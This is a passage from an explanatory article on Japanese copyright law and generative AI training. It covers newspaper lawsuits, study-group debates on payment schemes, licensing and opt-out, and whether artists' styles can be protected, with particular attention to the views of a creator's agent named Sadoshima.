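*Asahi* and *Nikkei* also allege that the company ignored their robots.txt files and that it competed unfairly by giving users false answers while naming the newspapers as sources. If true, these allegations support what the association said in 2023 about relying on companies to respect blocks voluntarily.

These were the first cases in Japan in which major news organisations sued a generative AI business. No judgment or settlement appears to have been announced, so the cases don't yet show whether Japanese law can change a large foreign company's behaviour. But they show that a publisher can identify such a company and sue it under existing law, which would be far harder with thousands of anonymous individuals. The plaintiffs also have lawyers and money, and the service named their articles as its sources. Illustrators usually lack those resources, and AI services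 don't usually name their work as a source.

As in the Bing example, the main complaint is about storing and repeating articles in a search service, so a victory would not necessarily give newspapers a right to refuse training. Holding the company responsible for its answers might also be difficult. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that in the United States, the AI search company Perplexity has asked a New York federal judge to narrow a lawsuit by the broadcaster CNN, arguing that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts.

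In June 2026 the owners of nearly 400 American newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies Sadoshima had thought might negotiate, for copying articles to train ChatGPT and Copilot without permission or payment. Japan Herald's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement* reports that the publishers called the copying a "death knell" for local journalism. An American court can consider that kind of harm when deciding whether the copying was fair use. A Japanese newspaper making the same claim about training in Japan would first have to show that Article 30-4 did not apply.

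## Since 2024: payment, artists' styles and the publishers' objections

Sadoshima's remark that copyrights "serve to generate profit" comes from a 2024 interview in *Kizuna*, a magazine of the Government of Japan, in which he was hopeful about AI. He said Toyota had succeeded worldwide by building better cars with the internal combustion engine, which came from abroad, and that Japanese companies could do something similar by fine-tuning AI into services that handle subtle tasks well. He also hoped AI translation would let overseas fans read new manga without delay, which would earn authors money regardless of the rules on AI training.

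Someone who thinks of copyright as a source of income will usually prefer a licence to a ban. Article 30-4 leaves an agent little to license for AI training, but some fine-tuning needs permission under the 2024 guidance. Sadoshima expected Japan to do well at fine-tuning, so an agent may have something to license there. He did not make that connection himself, and he may have used "fine tuning" loosely to mean any careful adaptation of a product.

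### Payment before traceability

The study group discussed payment, style and the protection of voices on 26 January 2024. According to the minutes, the chair asked Sadoshima for his views near the end, and he replied that he had nothing in particular to add. He was due to leave halfway through the next meeting, on 21 March, and its minutes contain no remark from him.

Sadoshima's clearest statement on payment is a comment that an official read out in his absence on 24 October 2025. He considered it very important for developers to disclose their training data, but difficult to achieve in practice. He therefore suggested setting up a payment scheme first, even a simple one, and improving traceability later. He added that AI systems could now generate many things from far less data than a few years earlier, and asked the government to lead in making rules that accounted for this.

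In 2023 he had welcomed the idea of sharing AI revenue with creators, but here he asked for a scheme. The comment, as the official relayed it, doesn't specify who would pay, whether payment would be compulsory or whether an owner could refuse to take part.

It also seems to conflict with his October 2023 warning that tracing musical influence would expose every songwriter to claims. The two positions are compatible if by traceability he meant a record of which works a developer copied. Such a record does not require the calculation he feared, of how much each work influenced a particular picture.

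According to the minutes, other members at the same meeting explained why traceability is difficult. Yosuke Okada said training data often comes in large ready-made sets, so a business can't realistically check where each item came from. Naoaki Okazaki, who builds language models at the Institute of Science Tokyo, said a model may learn from about 30 trillion words and then produce a few hundred. The same information appears in many of its sources, so it is hard to say which one the model used. In January 2024, Okazaki had warned that where the law is vague, a developer who discloses its data may invite lawsuits.

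Starting with payment gets around these problems only if the scheme can work without the missing information.

### Licences, creators' own models and a levy

Most of the study group favoured voluntary contracts. Ueno argued in January 2024 that developers have reason to pay even for works they may copy for free, because it is expensive to scan books, collect pages and arrange the data, and an owner can supply the material ready for analysis. The group's officials replied that some developers would still refuse, arguing that the law already lets them use the works. The officials hoped the restriction on fine-tuning would help, because a developer who needs permission has to negotiate.

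It is hard for copyright owners to know what to charge AI developers. In March 2024 Kensaku Fukui listed some offers reported in the press: several billion yen from OpenAI to the German publisher Axel Springer as part of a three-year deal, between 1 and 5 million dollars a year to other news companies, and 50 million dollars from Apple for several years. He could not tell exactly what the money bought, but guessed that it paid for a period of training, after which the developer could keep using the trained model indefinitely. An owner would find it hard to judge such an offer without knowing what the model would earn, so Fukui suggested giving owners a share of the model's later revenue or part ownership of it.

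In October 2025, Koji Okumura proposed licences that cover both training and output, so that a customer could safely use a generated picture even if it resembled a licensed work. Nobody knows the going rate for training alone, but permission to produce something similar is much like an ordinary content licence, which the industry already knows how to price. He thought this would work only for particular uses, since no developer can negotiate over everything in a large model's training data.

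This option best fits Sadoshima's account of an agent's job. Cork already manages its authors' copyrights and sells merchandise based on their work, so it could also sell this kind of licence. Such a licence would do much less for an illustrator whose pictures are useful to a developer only as part of a collection of millions.

A creator could also train a model on her own work and set the terms on which others use it. Kiyoshi Shin said in October 2025 that some animation and games companies were already training models only on internal material, or on one person's drawings, and that some had begun hiring outside firms to do this. The company then controls the model, and whether the artist benefits depends on her contract, because the company may own the copyright in what she drew for it.

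A collective body would reach more people. Toshiko Takenaka, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested one modelled on existing copyright licensing societies in written comments for the October 2025 meeting. It would spare owners from negotiating individually and give developers a clear set of terms. Yosuke Okada, who said developers like his company wanted to pay, also saw a case for it. Bank transfer fees would be enormous if a developer sent 100 or 200 yen each time it collected a page, but it could pay a licensing body in one sum.

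Yoshiyuki Tamura doubted that much of the money would reach creators. Because nobody can match outputs to individual works, he said, a collective body could only divide the money by some rough measure, such as how much of each owner's material is online. If developers paid 1 billion yen a year, administration took a tenth, and the body divided the rest equally among 10 million drawings, it would pay 90 yen per drawing. An artist with 500 drawings would receive 45,000 yen, or less than 300 dollars. A hobbyist with 5,000 sketches would receive ten times as much, even if nobody wanted pictures like hers. A formula that accounted for demand would be fairer, but it would need the kind of data Sadoshima expected to be hard to obtain.

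Tamura also thought a compulsory scheme would be too early because opinion among creators was changing. He said that established artists who have made little use of AI own much of the valuable work, while younger ones increasingly use AI in place of assistants. This objection is weaker, because an artist who uses AI may still want payment when a developer trains on her pictures. Shin told the same meeting that people who create with AI are copyright owners too and should share in any payments.

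The outline of the group's interim report in March 2024 described theoretical and practical limits on a uniform statutory scheme and favoured private arrangements. Atsushi Okada took a similar view in October 2025, calling compulsory payment neither realistic nor reasonable for the time being. If Sadoshima wanted a compulsory scheme, he disagreed with most of the members who spoke. A voluntary scheme would have been close to their view, but developers would have little reason to join one while Article 30-4 let them train without paying.

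### What people asked for in 2023

Many creators did not want a payment scheme. The Cabinet Office's public consultation in autumn 2023 drew more than 1,100 responses, which officials summarised for the January 2024 meeting. Some respondents thought developers owed nothing because the Act already allowed the training. Others opposed payment schemes because they wanted developers to get permission before collecting any data. Still others worried that people would claim money for works they did not own, and preferred to leave disputes to the courts.

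The demand for permission first is a problem for Sadoshima's proposal, which would pay artists after the training. An artist who doesn't want her drawings in a model at any price would gain nothing from it. It may even weaken her position, since developers could argue that she had been paid. Respondents also thought that selling data for fine-tuning would bring in little unless the law could stop people from fine-tuning on the same works without permission.

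In its reply to the consultation, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association questioned whether training a generative model has a non-enjoyment purpose, arguing that the aim is to satisfy users' intellectual and emotional wants. This argument would take most generative AI outside Article 30-4, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. The Article concerns enjoyment of what a particular work expresses, and someone can enjoy a generated story without enjoying any of the stories used in training.

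In its interim report of May 2024, the study group noted that some respondents had asked the government to protect style under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The officials also considered whether an artist could sue under general tort law. Okumura said he knew of practically no judgment since the Supreme Court's decision in the North Korea case that had upheld such a claim for something intellectual property law leaves unprotected. An artist who objects only to imitation of her style would therefore probably need a new law.

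Companies can restrict such imitation voluntarily. The interim report cites OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, which refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. But a company can drop such a restriction at any time, and the group noted that it was unclear how complete the list of artists was.

### A model trained on one artist's pages

Existing law gives an artist some protection when a developer fine-tunes a model on her work alone. Suppose a manga artist has drawn 800 pages about one heroine, who has a distinctive face, hairstyle and costume. A company downloads the pages and fine-tunes an image generator on them so that customers can order new pictures of the heroine.

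The company wants its model to reproduce creative expression that the pages have in common. According to a summary by the Agency for Cultural Affairs, fine-tuning on one creator's works in such a case may have an enjoyment purpose as well as an analytical one. Article 30-4 would then not apply, and the company would need the artist's permission to copy the pages unless another exception applied. She could object to the training itself, without waiting for a customer to publish an infringing picture.

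Now suppose another company uses the same 800 pages but wants to imitate only the artist's general style, such as her thin lines, large areas of black and low viewpoints. It checks that the model draws new characters in new scenes. Copyright law treats that style as an idea, so the company isn't trying to reproduce anything the artist owns. Article 30-4 would probably cover the copying unless the proviso applied. In the 2024 consultation, copyright owners argued that the proviso should apply, because large numbers of pictures in one creator's style can replace that creator. The copyright subcommittee could not agree on that.

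The reason for treating the companies differently is that copyright leaves ideas free for others to use. Manga artists learn from each other's ways of drawing, and a right over thin lines and low viewpoints would restrict people who have never used AI. Sadoshima made a similar point about music in 2023, when he said new artists often start out heavily influenced by one creator.

In practice the two cases are hard to separate. Both companies copy the same pages and may use the same software. A model that learns the artist's line will very likely also learn the heroine's face, since she appears throughout. There is also no clear point at which a way of drawing faces becomes one character's face. Large eyes are an idea, but a particular combination of eyes, hair and costume may be protected expression. Keiko Momii, who headed the agency's copyright division, told the study group in March 2024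 that the boundary depends on the individual case, and that calling something a style does not make every use of it acceptable.

Developers had trouble with this too. Shin said in January 2024 that businesses could not tell how far the protected expression in the training works extended, and he expected only court decisions to settle it. The artist has to prove what the company intended, but the company has most of the evidence.

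Sadoshima does not appear to have said where he would draw the line or whether the law should protect style. In 2023 he recognised that an engineer could take a musician's income by imitating her sound without infringing her copyright. His 2025 comment about AI systems needing less data is also relevant to imitation without fine-tuning, but he did not suggest how the new rules should treat it.

### Sora 2 and the objection to opt-out

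In their joint statement on Sora 2 in October 2025, publishers and artists' bodies objected to opt-out, a term that can refer to either training or output. An opt-out from training would give Japanese copyright owners more protection than they have now, because Article 30-4 applies even if they object. An opt-out from output would give them less, because anyone who publishes an infringing picture already needs the owner's permission, and failing to object in advance does not count as permission. The complaint about Sora 2's output therefore had a sound basis in existing law, but a general requirement of consent to training would need a change in the law.

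A week before the joint statement, the head of the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat made the point about output. He was replying to Masaaki Fukuda of the AI company Preferred Networks, who had asked the study group whether Japan's guidelines were any use if a foreign company could release a system that helped people infringe and then fix the problem by offering an opt-out. Fukuda wondered whether he had been wrong to urge consideration for copyright owners, since this might have held back Japanese technology while foreign companies went ahead. The official said that he knew of no Japanese guideline allowing opt-out at the output stage, and that under the 2024 guidance a company that fails to install reasonable safeguards may itself be liable for infringing output.

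It was less clear that anyone would enforce this. Fukui told the same meeting that if a user asked for famous Japanese characters, ChatGPT would still draw them exactly, so even an opt-out might not be working.

Opting out of training is especially difficult for manga artists, because blocking crawlers from their own websites does not affect the many copies of their work on other people's sites. Fukui said in March 2024 that the three largest pirate sites for manga in English received more than 250 million visits a month. Such sites do not usually have robots.txt files, and he believed they were the main source of manga for AI training.

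At the study group's next meeting, on 17 November 2025, one member proposed legally requiring developers to obey robots.txt and paywalls. Another opposed an opt-out right because Japan wanted to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop AI. The official summary does not name either member.

The summary also contains an unattributed comment that would fit Sadoshima. The speaker said many Japanese animation and games companies have only a few legal staff and can't take on American or Chinese AI platforms. The speaker also said that income from free-riding on Japanese content was growing far faster than income from piracy, and that this might stop the industry from becoming a major exporter. The speaker wanted a way to act against infringers even if the copyright owner had not sued. If this was Sadoshima, his position had changed a lot since May 2023, when he was concerned about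 creators making false accusations. But the comment is weak evidence of his views, because the summary has no attendance list, the remarks don't follow the members' usual order, and other members also know the industry well.

The government chose a voluntary code. Three publishing associations told the study group in April 2026 that developers of commercial AI should, as a rule, train only under licences agreed in advance. They also wanted strong filters against output resembling existing works and famous characters, and pressure on foreign companies to comply. Sadoshima was absent from that meeting, according to the minutes. By August the revised draft was somewhat closer to what the software industry wanted. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the draft reflected some of its proposals and now covered far fewer businesses.

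### Which demands could Sadoshima accept?

Sadoshima could most easily accept the demand for payment, since he asked for a payment scheme himself. He also agreed with the publishers that disclosure matters, though they might object to the order in which he puts payment and disclosure. Owners who don't know what a company copied can't tell whether its payment is fair, so a simple scheme could leave creators with low rates that are hard to raise later.

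Filters on AI output fit Sadoshima's view of copyright as a source of income, because Cork would struggle to sell a licence for pictures of an author's character if an AI service supplied them for free. He told the newspapers in 2023 that Cork would be in trouble if people could freely produce works similar to its own. He does not seem to have commented on the publishers' request for filters, or on Sora 2 by name.

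Sadoshima could probably accept prior consent only in part. He had called the newspapers' demand reasonable and expected negotiation with large companies to be possible, so he might accept a licensing requirement for those companies while still doubting that it could bind individuals. His proposal to start with payment suggests that training would continue while officials worked out the details. That compromise is workable for a publisher who mainly wants a better price, but it doesn't address the demand of people in the 2023 consultation who wanted the right to refuse.

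Protection of style would be the hardest demand for Sadoshima to accept if he still holds his 2023 view of how artists develop. A right strong enough to stop an AI company from imitating a successful manga artist could also give that artist a claim against a young admirer who draws by hand. The government could try to limit the right to imitation by AI, but Sadoshima has argued that artists already alternate between working on a drawing by hand and with AI tools. The government would have to decide which of those drawings the rule covered.
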